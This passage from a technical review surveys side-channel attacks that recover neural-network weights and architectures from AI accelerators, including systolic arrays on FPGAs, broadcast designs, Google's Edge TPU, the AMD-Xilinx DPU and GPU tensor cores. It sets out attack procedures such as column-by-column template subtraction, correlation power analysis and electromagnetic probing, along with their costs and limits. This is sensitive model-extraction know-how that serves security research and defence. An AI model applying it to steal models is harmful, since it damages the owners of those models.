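Li and colleagues identified the staggered timing of a weight-stationary array as the cause. The table shows what each PE writes into its result register as an input vector (a, b, c) passes through the array. The PEs are numbered row by row, so PE1 to PE3 form the top row.

| Cycle | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PE1: 23a | | |
| 2 | PE4: 23a − 107b | PE2: 120a | |
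| 3 | PE7: 23a − 107b + 74c | PE5: 120a + 73b | PE3: −6a |
| 4 | | PE8: 120a + 73b − 96c | PE6: −6a − 31b |
| 5 | | | PE9: −6a − 31b + 17c |

In the third cycle, PE3 and PE5 both write a value that depends on a. If a is 10 and b is 4, PE3 writes −60 and PE5 writes 1,492. If the next vector has −10 and 4, PE3 writes 60 and PE5 writes −908. Both registers change sign and flip many bits, so an attacker targeting PE3 cannot treat PE5's power draw as independent noise. Li and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.29 between the numbers of bits flipping in these two PEs, and of −0.13 between PE6 and PE8.

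Collecting more traces does not remove this interference, because it recurs with the inputs instead of averaging out. But within a single column, PEs active in the same cycle work on different input vectors, and the group found no correlation between them.

The strength of the interference depends on the secret weights. PE3 and PE5 often change sign together because a has the larger weight in PE5's sum. PE2 and PE4 also share the input a, but b dominates in PE4, so their correlation is only 0.01. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* covers the more severe case in which all PEs receive the same input in the same cycle.

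These correlations do not fully explain why the first column failed, because none of its three PEs has a correlation above 0.01 with any PE in another column. A likely reason is that a wrong guess for the first column can match what a neighbouring PE writes. In the second cycle, an attacker who guesses 120 and 0 for the first two weights of column 1 predicts that PE4 writes 120a. PE4 writes something else, but PE2 writes 120a in that cycle, so the wrong guess predicts part of the measured power perfectly. In the third cycle, the guess 120, 73 and 0 likewise matches what PE5 writes.

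This would also explain the weakness of the last column. The final choice among the 50 combinations depends on the column's bottom PE, PE9, which writes its result when every other PE has finished with that input vector. Li and colleagues give a simpler version of this explanation, that the inputs stop moving when they reach the last column.

### Subtracting one column at a time

Since the last column can be recovered without help, an attacker with an identical device can remove it from the traces and continue with the column before it. The successful attack went as follows:

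1. The attacker records the target's power consumption for a set of known inputs and recovers the last column with the single-column method.
2. The attacker loads the recovered weights into the last column of the identical device, sets all the other weights to zero, and records a template trace for every input in the original set.
3. Subtracting each template trace from the matching target trace removes most of the power drawn by the last column and by the movement of the inputs. The middle column is now the last one still visible, and the attacker recovers it in the same way.
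4. The attacker loads both recovered columns into the identical device, records a second set of template traces, subtracts them from the original traces and recovers the first column.

Li and colleagues recovered all nine weights using 60,000 traces from the target and 120,000 template traces. The first and last columns needed 20,000 target traces each, and the middle column needed 40,000. The often-quoted figure of 40,000 counts only target traces. An attacker who used that minimum would also have to record 80,000 template traces, for a total of 120,000.

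Subtracting the traces increases the random measurement noise, because the difference contains the noise of both. The subtraction still helps the attacker here because it removes a systematic error that collecting more traces would not, and the random noise it adds averages out over many traces.

An error in one column carries over to the next, because the template then removes the wrong power. The effect depends on the error. If every recovered weight in a column is half its true value, the template flips almost the same number of bits as the real column and still removes most of its power. The attack could then continue without any sign that the recovered weights were wrong.

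The attacker needs the target only for the first set of traces, so someone who could borrow it for a day might record those and do the rest at home. The template sets have to be recorded one after another because each requires the weights recovered in the previous round.

The number of template sets grows with the number of columns. With 256 columns, as in Google's first TPU, an attacker would need 255 sets. At 40,000 traces each, that is about 10 million template traces for a single tile of weights, and a network can have hundreds of tiles. The total would be higher if a larger array needed more traces per column, which Li and colleagues did not test. They expected the work required to rise in proportion to the number of weights, and suggested that placing a fine electromagnetic probe over one column might reduce it. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) count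 the attack among those that recover only a small number of weights from small models.

### Where would the identical device come from?

For a mass-produced accelerator, the second device may be easy to get. Kurian and colleagues note that Google's compiler for the Edge TPU is public and that the same module is available on a development board and for use in finished products. Anybody can buy the board and run their own network on it. Kurian and colleagues' experiments recovered a network's architecture but not its weights, and they let the attacker switch between known and unknown networks on the same equipment.

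An attacker who runs their own network on a commercial chip has less control over the array than Li and colleagues, who could set each weight directly and knew exactly when each PE would use it. On a commercial chip, the compiler decides how to divide a layer into tiles, and the Edge TPU's compiler applies optimisations that Google does not disclose. If it treated a matrix with many zero columns differently from an ordinary one, the template traces would no longer align with the target's.

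A manufacturer can also make the second device harder to obtain, for example by designing its own chip and having it accept only networks that the company has signed. The certification of smart cards offers a way to judge how much this helps. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, assigns points to everything an attack requires, with more points for things that are harder to get. A sample whose secret the attacker knows or can set has its own scale:

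| Who can get such a sample or its secret | Points |
|---|---|
| Anyone | 0 |
| Outsiders who have signed a non-disclosure agreement | 2 |
| Specific teams under strict controls | 5 |
| A few people within the developer's organisation | 9 |

For comparison, specialised equipment such as a high-end oscilloscope adds 3 points when an attacker first works out an attack. The scale is not meant for AI chips, but by its logic a development board on open sale would add no points, while a closely guarded engineering sample would add more than 3.

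ENISA also warns of "sibling products", which share features with the target but have fewer protections or more functions. A locked camera could be vulnerable this way if its manufacturer sold the same chip in an open development kit. If the kit's suitability as a substitute is not public knowledge, an attacker would still have to discover it, and ENISA allows 2 points for that effort.

Even two chips of the same model differ. In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) criticised the common practice of using the same device as both the practice device and the target. Their experiments showed that ignoring the differences between devices can easily make an attack look ten times as efficient as it is.

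This criticism applies to recent work too. *Guess My Weight* assumes that the attacker has a second microcontroller of the same type, but the researchers reprogrammed a single board between the two phases. They recorded 50,000 traces with known weights, then recovered one 32-bit floating-point weight exactly from 171 further traces, with a 99% success rate. Li and colleagues do not say whether they recorded their templates on a second board.

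Subtraction may tolerate differences in power better than differences in timing. If the second device drew 5% more power for every flipped bit, subtracting its trace would still remove about 95% of the unwanted signal, and the attacker could correct the rest by scaling the template. A small difference in timing would be worse, because the sharp peaks in the two traces would no longer cancel. The Texas experiment does not show how large these effects would be between two real accelerators.

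### Template attacks and zero inputs

An attacker can also use an identical device for a template attack. The attacker first profiles the device, learning what its traces typically look like for each class of value and how they vary, and then chooses the weight that makes the target's traces most probable. This can extract more information from each trace than correlation, which measures only how closely the traces rise and fall with a single prediction. *Guess My Weight* uses a template attack, and its profiling required almost 300 times as many traces as the attack itself.

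*SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) describes CPA and a template attack on a simulated accelerator. The researchers wrote their model in SystemC, a set of C++ tools for simulating hardware. They checked its power estimates against an industry-standard tool that works from the chip's individual gates and connections. Both attacks led to what they call total information leakage.

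Success against simulated power is little indication of how many traces an attack on a real chip would require. The researchers did add artificial noise to see how it affected the attacks, and they proposed that designers use such simulations to detect leaks early.

An attacker who can choose the inputs might also try to avoid the subtraction by setting some of them to zero, a method Potluri and Koushanfar described for parallel hardware. Li and colleagues used random inputs and did not test this method.

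Whether zero inputs can deactivate a column depends on how inputs move through the array. In the Texas array, every input passes through all three columns, so setting a to zero removes one product from each column (those of PE1, PE2 and PE3) and leaves all three columns active. The attacker then faces a smaller problem of the same kind, in which b and c still reach neighbouring columns at the same time.

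A complete network also restricts the attack because users can choose only the first layer's inputs. Each later layer takes its inputs from the layer before. To silence part of the array in a later layer, the attacker would first have to recover the earlier weights and then find network inputs that produce zeros in the right places.

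## How parallel processing elements hide one another's weights

In the Texas array, neighbouring columns interfered because their partial sums contained some of the same inputs. This interference is stronger in a broadcast design, a simpler kind of accelerator that sends each input to all its PEs at once. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (January 2026), Brosch, Probst and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich varied the number of PEs in such a design to find out when CPA stops working.

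### The broadcast design and its power model

In a broadcast design, each PE computes one neuron and keeps the partial sum in its own result register. Suppose the inputs are 5 and then 1. A PE with weights 3 and 4 stores 15 and then 19. Its neighbour, with weights 2 and 6, receives the same inputs in the same cycles and stores 10 and then 16.

Brosch and colleagues assumed that only the result registers affect the power consumption. The registers start at zero, and their model treats the chip's power consumption at each step as the total number of bits that flip in them. In the example, four bits flip in the first PE and two in the second during the first step, and three flip in each during the second step. The attacker sees only the total, which is 6 both times.

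The model leaves out measurement noise and everything else on the chip, which makes it the best case for an attacker. With a single PE, the correct weight guess has a correlation of exactly 1. The group ran 10,000 simulations for each number of PEs, using random 8-bit weights and inputs and 32-bit result registers.

The simulated attacker guesses the weights of one PE at a time and treats the power used by the rest of the chip as noise. A correct guess for every PE at once would match the total power perfectly, but eight PEs have 256⁸ possible combinations of first weights, or about 18 quintillion.

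### Independent noise and shared inputs

The power consumption of processing elements that work on unrelated inputs averages out as the attacker takes more traces. *Power Analysis Attacks*, a textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, includes a rule of thumb for the number of traces an attack needs. It is usually given as 28/ρ², where ρ is the correlation of the correct guess.

The 28 comes from the random error of a correlation, which is about 1/√N for N traces, so the difference between two correlations has an error of about √(2/N). To be 99.99% sure the right guess is ahead of a wrong one whose true correlation is zero, the attacker needs ρ to be 3.72 times this error. Solving for N gives 2 × 3.72² / ρ², or about 28/ρ².

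For example, with 16 equally active and independent PEs and no other noise, the right guess has a correlation of 1/√16, or 0.25. The attacker needs 28/0.0625, or about 450, traces. For 65,536 PEs, the same calculation gives about 1.8 million traces.

The rule relies on wrong guesses having a true correlation near zero, and a shared input breaks this assumption. The toy attack shows how. Suppose two PEs hold the weights 3 and 1 and both receive the inputs 1, 2, 5 and 7:

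| Input | Ones in 3 × input | Ones in 1 × input | Total power | Prediction for the wrong guess 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The guess 5 has a correlation of 1 with the total, although neither PE holds a 5. The two correct guesses, 3 and 1, reach only 0.90 each. Repeating the measurements would not change this, because there is no noise to average out. Using more inputs would help here, since 5 fits only by coincidence, but such coincidences become harder to rule out with many PEs.

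A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the predictions for any two weights in use have a correlation of 0.2 because they depend on the same input. Suppose also that one wrong guess has a correlation of 0.25 with each of them. If n PEs have equal variance, the right guess for one PE has a correlation of √((1 + 0.2(n − 1)) / n) with the total, and the wrong guess has a correlation of 0.25 × √(n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1))).

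| PEs | Right guess, independent inputs | Right guess, shared input | Wrong guess, shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The right guess's correlation stays high because the PEs share an input. As PEs are added, the common parts of their power consumption add up, while the parts specific to each weight partly cancel, so the total increasingly reflects an average PE. The right guess resembles that average somewhat, but a wrong guess may resemble it more. These correlations contain no random error, so an attacker with unlimited traces would still pick the wrong weight at 64 PEs.

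### The fitted law

The simulations by Brosch and colleagues show the same levelling off. They fitted a curve to the correlation of the right guess:

correlation = a · exp(−b · n) + c,

where n is the number of PEs. The constant c is the level at which the correlation settles, a sets the size of the part that disappears, and b sets how fast it disappears. All three depend on which multiplication the attacker targets:

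| Target | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multiplication | 0.369 | 0.637 | 0.534 |
| Second | 0.392 | 0.450 | 0.465 |
| Fourth | 0.439 | 0.456 | 0.431 |
| Eighth | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.393 |

For four PEs and the eighth multiplication, the exponential term is 0.482 × exp(−2.028), or 0.063, and the predicted correlation is 0.46. Other values follow in the same way:

| PEs | First multiplication | Second | Eighth |
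|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The curve does not fit a single PE. It gives 0.73 for the first multiplication and 0.68 for the eighth, while the simulation gives exactly 1 for both. These errors are about ten times the largest deviation the group reports, so the curve is better treated as a summary for several PEs.

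The group attributes the correlation's lower limit to the width of the result register, which restricts the number of possible power values. Register width can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation would keep falling as 1/√n for n independent PEs with the same registers. The shared input must therefore stop it from falling further.

The first multiplication is the worst target, even though its correlation stays highest in the table, because aliasing raises the scores of wrong guesses too. In the simulation, a wrong guess overtook the right one at about 10 PEs for the first multiplication and at about 15 for later ones.

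To attack a later target, the attacker has to know or guess all the earlier weights. The first eight weights have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which the group takes as the most an attacker could try.

### Eight PEs on a real chip

Brosch and colleagues then built the design on a Xilinx Artix-7 FPGA and measured its power consumption through a resistor in the supply line. They ran the chip at only 1 MHz because, at higher speeds, the capacitors on the supply line spread each cycle's power consumption into the following cycles. The oscilloscope took 625 samples per cycle. The group recorded 100,000 traces for each number of processing elements, using the same weights and inputs for each number so that the results could be compared.

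With one processing element, the attack on the first two weights together needed about 20,000 traces. The right pair of weights had a correlation of about 0.79, only slightly higher than the best wrong pair's correlation of about 0.77.

With several PEs, there are as many right answers as PEs, and finding any of them would help the attacker. With about eight or more PEs, however, a wrong pair scored higher than all the right ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attack still works at exactly eight. The group also attacked the eighth weight, assuming the attacker already knew the previous seven. This also failed with eight or more PEs, although the simulation had suggested that later steps would be easier to attack. Weights from a network trained to recognise handwritten digits gave similar results to random ones.

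The group attributes the difference between 15 PEs in theory and eight in practice to noise and other physical effects. Random noise is probably not the main cause, because it lowers all correlations by the same factor and so cannot explain why the correlation of the best wrong guess for a single PE rose from about 0.2 in the simulation to 0.77 on the chip. With 100,000 traces, the random error of a correlation is also only about 0.003. A more likely cause is activity that depends on the inputs but is missing from the power model, such as loading the next input. If so, an attacker with a more accurate power model, perhaps obtained from an identical device, might succeed with more than eight PEs. The Munich experiments did not include such an attacker.

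Zhu, Lin and Zhou report a similar effect in *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* and propose using it as a defence. They studied convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition and divide their data into channels, such as the red, green and blue parts of a picture. Processing channels in parallel reduced the attacks' success rate from 97.13% to 5.46% on average.

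### What the SNR thresholds mean

Brosch and colleagues also expressed their result as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) to make it less dependent on the number of PEs, counting the combined power consumption of all the other PEs as noise. They report that an attack needs an SNR of at least 0.045 on average and about 0.1 in the worst case. Later in the paper, they put the boundary at about 0.02, both for the theoretical limit of 15 PEs and for the measurements with eight.

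The paper does not reconcile these figures. The simplified calculation above happens to agree with the lowest. The other 14 PEs would have a combined variance of 14 + 14 × 13 × 0.2, or about 50 times the target's, which gives an SNR of 0.02. If the PEs were independent, their combined variance would be only 14 times the target's, and the SNR would be 0.07.

Applying any of the thresholds to another design requires checking where the noise comes from. An SNR of 0.045 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, and one of 0.02 to about 0.14. If the noise were independent, an attacker would need only about 650 and 1,400 traces by the rule of thumb, which are easy to record. Li and colleagues recovered a single column at a correlation of 0.063, an SNR of only 0.004. Attacks on the broadcast design fail at a much higher SNR because the interference favours wrong guesses, and the SNR measures only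 the size of the interference.

### Is whole-chip power analysis then harmless?

Brosch and colleagues conclude that CPA on a chip's overall power consumption is no serious threat once enough PEs work in parallel. They even call masking, which hides values behind random numbers, unnecessary against this attack. Their evidence supports this for plain CPA on a broadcast design when the attacker guesses one PE's weights at a time and has no identical device to practise on.

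Some methods of avoiding interference that work on other designs work poorly on a broadcast design, where all PEs operate in step. Setting an input to zero suppresses the signal from every PE in that step, so it cannot isolate one neuron. Li and colleagues subtracted the effect of known weights column by column, but this requires a first set of weights that the attacker can recover without already knowing others, such as the last column of their array. A broadcast design has no PE whose weights can be recovered first in this way.

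However, PEs hide one another's weights only while they are busy. Suppose an accelerator with eight PEs runs a layer of ten neurons. It would process eight neurons first and the remaining two afterwards, with six PEs idle. Those two neurons would be much easier to attack.

The two limits can also give opposite predictions for the same product. The group discusses an 8 by 8 accelerator for recognising spoken keywords, in which each row multiplies one input by eight different weights. CPA should work on it according to the noise-free limit of 15, but not according to the measured limit of eight, and the 56 PEs in the other rows add more noise. A designer who relied on parallelism alone would have little margin for error if an attacker improved the power model.

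The group warns that its findings may not apply directly to systolic arrays, because the PEs do not necessarily process the same input at the same time. If the inputs are distinct and independent, the group expects an attacker to succeed by taking more measurements. It cites the arrays of Yoshida and colleagues, where CPA succeeded, as such a case. Li and colleagues' array seems to be a mixed case, because only some of its PEs interfered with one another.

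In a full weight-stationary array of 256 by 256 PEs, the inputs from one vector spread along a diagonal. At any moment, at most 256 PEs are working on the same vector as the target, and the other 65,280 or more are working on different ones. If the vectors are random, an attacker with enough traces could average away the effect of the PEs working on different vectors, but not the interference along the diagonal. The PEs on the diagonal are at different stages of their sums and share only some of the inputs, so their interference should be weaker than in a broadcast design with 256 PEs. The Munich law can't be used to predict whether it would still be strong enough to hide the weights, and Brosch and colleagues leave mixtures of shared and distinct inputs to future research.

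### Measuring one part of the chip

An attacker can also reduce the interference physically, by holding a small electromagnetic probe close to the chip's surface so that it mainly picks up emissions from the PEs beneath it. Three members of the Munich group, Probst, Brosch and Sigl, had already tried this on a spiking neural network, in which neurons communicate by pulses. *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons within Spiking Neural Networks* describes their attack on a layer of 100 neurons. Whenever a pulse arrives at an input, every neuron in the layer adds its own weight for that input to a running total. The neurons therefore share their inputs, as in the broadcast design, but do not multiply them by weights.

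The weights were 4 bits wide, so a pair of weights had 256 possible combinations. In a noise-free simulation of whole-chip power with 100 neurons, the attack ranked the correct pair among roughly the top four in only 4.4% of cases, compared with 1.6% by chance. The chip's total power therefore still contained a little information about the individual neuron, but not enough to be useful.

Probst and colleagues recorded the power consumption and local electromagnetic emission of an Artix-7 chip at the same time. Two million power traces of the whole chip did not reveal the weights, but about 2,000 electromagnetic traces were enough when the probe was placed to pick up a single neuron.

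The group removed the chip's packaging to get a stronger signal for the local measurement. An owner might notice the removal, and a mistake can destroy the chip. The attacker also has to find each neuron and measure it separately, so the work grows with the size of the network.

How precisely the probe has to aim depends on the chip. Brosch and colleagues write that in theory it may pick up as many as 15 PEs that share an input, but they recommend four or fewer for their own FPGA. At four PEs per position, an array of 64 PEs would need at least 16 positions, and one of 65,536 would need more than 16,000. PEs are also usually smaller and closer together on a purpose-built chip than on an FPGA, which makes them harder to separate. The experiment with 100 neurons does not show how well a probe could separate PEs on a commercial accelerator.

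## What has been recovered from commercial accelerators

The researchers in the previous experiments built all their systolic arrays themselves. Attackers have so far recovered mainly the network's architecture, and very few weights, from accelerators that companies sell or license.

Architecture is easier to recover than weights because it determines how many operations the chip performs and when. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a kernel slides across the image. At each position, the chip multiplies the kernel's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. On a 28 by 28 image, a 3 by 3 kernel has 676 positions and needs 6,084 multiplications. A 5 by 5 kernel has 576 positions and needs 14,400, whatever its weights are. This difference can be visible in a single power trace, while changing one weight affects only which bits flip in a few registers.

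The count also depends on the stride, which is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step, and the padding, which is a border of empty pixels around the image. A layer has one or more filters, each of which contains one kernel for every input channel and produces one output channel.

| Accelerator | Architecture recovered | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVDLA, an open-source design | Layer types and most settings | Not attempted |
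| Google Edge TPU, a chip | Almost all layer settings | Not attempted |
| AMD-Xilinx DPU, an encrypted design for FPGAs | Layer types, number of layers, kernel sizes | Single-channel kernels in the first two layers |
| Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB device | Which of several known networks is running | A few binary weights |

### Reading layer settings from an open design

Nvidia publishes the design of its NVDLA accelerator and uses it in some of its Jetson Xavier modules. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay loaded the smallest version of the design onto an FPGA test board, together with a processor running Linux. They attacked this FPGA implementation, which ran at only 50 MHz, rather than a commercial chip.

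The group trained about 28 variants of a four-layer network and compared their power traces. Larger kernels lengthened the trace, more padding added peaks to it, and a larger stride shortened it. The traces also revealed the number of filters, because this version of NVDLA processes at most eight at a time. A layer with 20 filters runs in three rounds of 8, 8 and 4. An attacker who counts three rounds knows that the layer has at most 24 filters, and the lower power consumption in the last round shows that it processed only four.

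Gupta and colleagues then trained neural networks to recognise these patterns. They tested this method on LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, and reported recovering its settings with more than 95% accuracy.

They did not try to recover weights, which would probably be much harder. NVDLA sends each input to all eight of its multiply-accumulate units at once, and CPA on the Munich group's similar design stopped working at about eight units. In many steps, each NVDLA unit also adds two products, so an attacker would have to guess two weights at a time.

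### The Edge TPU, one layer at a time

In TPUXtract, Kurian and colleagues recovered layer settings from Google's Edge TPU without knowing the chip's internal design, which Google does not disclose. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and scanned the chip's surface in a 10 by 10 grid to find where its electromagnetic signal was strongest.

They considered 5,528 possible configurations for each layer, of which 5,000 were fully connected layers with different sizes and activation functions. A layer's trace also depends on the layers before it, because they determine the size of its input. Preparing reference traces for every combination of two layers would therefore require about 30 million of them. The group avoided this by recovering one layer at a time:

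1. The attacker records the target network's electromagnetic emission during an inference.
2. The attacker runs a test network for each possible first layer on the same type of device and records one trace, or template, for each.
3. A program slides every template along the target's trace and calculates the Pearson correlation at each position. The highest value identifies the layer's settings and where it begins.
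4. The attacker builds new test networks that start with the recovered layer and vary the second one. This continues until the target's trace ends.

TPUXtract uses the same correlation coefficient as CPA but compares the shapes of two measured traces, whereas CPA compares many measurements with predicted numbers of flipped bits. One trace per template is therefore enough for TPUXtract, and the attacker never has to predict what a register contains.

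Each layer took about three hours, mostly to record templates. At that rate, the 28 layers of MobileNet V1, an image-recognition network for small devices, would take three and a half days. The largest network tested, with 242 layers, would take a month.

The group tested 18 networks and recovered an average of 99.91% of their settings, with no mistakes in 14 of the networks. In MobileNet V2, one of the other four, the attack got one of 308 settings wrong, finding 963 neurons in a layer that has 965.

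In their accuracy tests, Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would correctly guess some of the connections between layers. Seventeen of the 18 networks contain layers that combine the outputs of two earlier layers. One input comes from the layer immediately before, but the trace does not show where the other comes from. For layers that add their inputs, the group could find the source by setting the weights of possible source layers to zero and looking for a weaker signal. This method requires a way to alter the target network, and it did not work for layers that concatenate their inputs.

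The TPUXtract attack recovers no weights, and a network with the right layers but random weights would give useless answers. Kurian's claim in NC State University's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, that the attackers "have effectively made a copy of the AI model" is therefore misleading.

### Weights from an encrypted design

In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024), Gongye, Luo, Xu and Fei recovered some weights from the DPU (deep learning processing unit). AMD-Xilinx supplies this accelerator design in encrypted form for use on its FPGAs, so customers can run it but cannot read its circuit description.

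Gongye's group first had to find out how the accelerator organises its work, which Yoshida and colleagues had assumed the attacker already knew. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes how the group used electromagnetic measurements to work out the order in which the DPU moves and processes data. Encrypting a design therefore may not stop an attacker from learning what CPA requires.

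The next step was to recover the network's architecture. Each type of layer accesses data differently and leaves a different pattern in the trace. According to Horváth and colleagues, the group used these patterns to identify the number and types of layers and the kernel sizes. Kurian and colleagues note in an overview that the attack did not recover the padding, stride or activation functions.

Kernel shapes can be hard to tell apart. Horváth and colleagues compared a 1 by 4 kernel with a 2 by 2 kernel on a commercial Xilinx accelerator, using 224 by 224 images. Both kernels have four weights, and their numbers of positions differ by less than half a percent (224 × 221 = 49,504 and 223 × 223 = 49,729). The traces looked almost identical, apart from a slight difference in timing. An attacker who assumes that all kernels are square, as most published attacks do, would probably mistake the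 1 by 4 kernel for a 2 by 2 kernel.

*Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware* describes SNATCH, an attack on the same DPU design. It recovers a network's architecture after training on known networks.

Once Gongye's group knew the kernel size, they could apply CPA to the partial sums. They recovered kernels in the first two layers, but only for filters with one input channel and one output channel. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* calls this a "simplified corner case".

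More channels make the attack harder because the DPU processes them in parallel. If the chip adds the products from two input channels in the same step, the attacker has to guess two weights together, or three for a colour image. Each additional output channel adds another set of weights that use the same inputs at the same time. With two input and two output channels, guessing all four weights together would require testing about 4.3 billion combinations.

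Horváth and colleagues point out that the attack also required carefully chosen inputs. With colour images, it could help somewhat to set two of the three colour channels to zero, so that only one weight per filter affects the result, but the signals of the different filters would still overlap.

The second layer is harder still, because the attacker cannot set its inputs directly. If the first layer has 32 filters, the second receives 32 channels, and the attacker cannot simply turn off 31 of them. This problem does not arise when there is only one channel.

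Some later summaries make the result sound more general than it is. For example, *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists it among attacks that achieved "high-accuracy model recovery", but does not mention the restriction to single-channel kernels.

### A few binary weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick

Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 is a neural network accelerator that plugs into a USB port. In 2021, Won and colleagues measured its electromagnetic emission while it ran a binarised neural network, in which each weight is one of two values, usually −1 or +1.

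According to Gupta and colleagues, Won's group used CPA to find some leakage that correlated with the weights but could not recover all of them, even though having two candidates instead of 256 should have made this an easy target. The group also had trouble locating the inference in the trace and left recovery of the full model to future work. Kurian and colleagues say the group recovered only a few weights and assumed that the attacker already knew the layer settings.

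Random guessing gets about half of binary weights right, so to show that an attack works, researchers have to report how much better it does than chance.

Won and colleagues had more success with other methods. In one study, they used execution times to identify which network from the ResNet and VGG families was running on the stick. In another, they used a cold-boot attack, cooling the memory of the attached Raspberry Pi so that it kept its contents after losing power. Kurian and colleagues report that this attack recovered weights, among other data. The attack reads stored data instead of inferring weights from the accelerator's emissions, so memory encryption could prevent it.

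### No published weight recovery from a commercial systolic array

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers weights from a commercial systolic array. The Edge TPU would be an obvious target because anyone can buy one, but the known attacks on it recover only layer settings or the network's inputs. TPUXtract recovers the layer settings, and *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, shows how to recover the inputs from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

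*No TPU Left Behind* mentions studies that used CPA to extract weights from "TPU systolic-array-based accelerators". This presumably refers to FPGA experiments such as those of Yoshida and Li, whose arrays resemble Google's design, rather than to attacks on Google's own chips. The paper's own experiments on the Edge TPU test a defence and do not extract weights.

Kurian and colleagues found evidence that the chip leaks information. They recorded one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, then divided the difference between the two averages by its statistical uncertainty. By convention, a result above 4.5 counts as leakage. Such a result shows that the emission depends on the data being processed, which CPA requires, but not that an attacker could identify any weight. The proposed defence brought the result below 4.5 for most of a network.

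Recovering weights from the Edge TPU would be difficult partly because the chip probably has far more processing elements than the arrays on which attacks have succeeded. Kurian and colleagues assumed a 64 by 64 array, or 4,096 elements. If each element does one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 500 MHz, the array performs 4.1 trillion operations a second, which roughly matches the 4 trillion that Google advertises.

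The measurements would also have to be more detailed. TPUXtract used about 2.5 samples per clock cycle, compared with 333 in Li and colleagues' attack. This was enough to recognise the shape of a whole layer, but CPA has to detect small differences at the moment a particular register changes. The attacker would also have to work out what that register contains, as Gongye's group did for the DPU.

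TPUXtract did not attempt to recover weights, so none of this shows that the Edge TPU is safe. Researchers have recovered weights from other commercial hardware, including Nvidia's Jetson GPUs in *BarraCUDA* (2023), but GPUs organise their calculations differently from the Edge TPU.

### What is an architecture worth without the weights?

An attacker who knows the architecture can sometimes find the weights elsewhere, because some products use a published network with its public weights. If the recovered architecture matches such a network, the attacker can download that network and, where the device's output is visible, check whether its outputs match the device's.

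If the developer trained the network on private data, the attacker has to train a substitute. Gupta and colleagues argue that knowing the network's structure reduces the data and time this takes. The attacker could also send inputs to the device and train the substitute to reproduce its outputs. The substitute would behave similarly, but its weights would differ from the originals.

An imperfect substitute can still be useful. Horváth and colleagues describe using one to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes meant to make a network give the wrong answer. Changes that fool one network often fool another with a similar structure, so an attacker could develop them on the substitute and try them on the real device.

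Architecture recovery can also prepare for an attack on the weights. All the weight-recovery methods that Horváth and colleagues reviewed require the attacker to know the architecture already or recover it first. If an attacker mistakes a 1 by 4 kernel for a 2 by 2 one, for example, the predictions for the third weight will use a pixel from the wrong row, and CPA will probably fail from that point on.

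*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) cites an earlier attack that observed memory accesses and left 24 possible structures for AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Without further information, an attacker might have to train a substitute network for each structure.

The value of a recovered architecture also depends on how unusual it is. TPUXtract's 18 test networks were all models that Google offers for download. If a camera maker trained MobileNet V2 on its own private pictures, an attacker who recovers all 308 settings learns which public design the company used, but not the millions of weights that came from that training. If the company designed the network itself, the settings may be valuable too.

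## Electromagnetic recovery of weights from GPU tensor cores

Two published attacks recover weights from Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The more recent one targets tensor cores, the GPU components closest in function to a systolic array.

### How a tensor core differs from a systolic array

A GPU runs many sequences of instructions, called threads, at once. Nvidia's GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, called warps. Each warp runs on a streaming multiprocessor (SM), a block of the chip with its own registers and general-purpose arithmetic units (CUDA cores). Newer models also have tensor cores in each SM. A single warp instruction can multiply two small matrices on a tensor core and add the result to a third.

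*Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs* (2018) proposes a design for tensor cores based on measurements of Nvidia's Volta chips. In this design, each tensor core multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices per clock cycle, using sixteen units that each compute a four-element dot product.

Systolic arrays and tensor cores both contain many multipliers and use the same weights with many inputs, but they add up the products differently. With the weights 3, 4 and 2 and the inputs 5, 1 and 6, a weight-stationary array writes the running sums 15, 19 and 31 in successive cycles. A dot-product unit computes the products 15, 4 and 12 at the same time, adds them in a network of adders, and outputs only 31. An attacker who can observe only that result has to guess three weights together instead of one after another.

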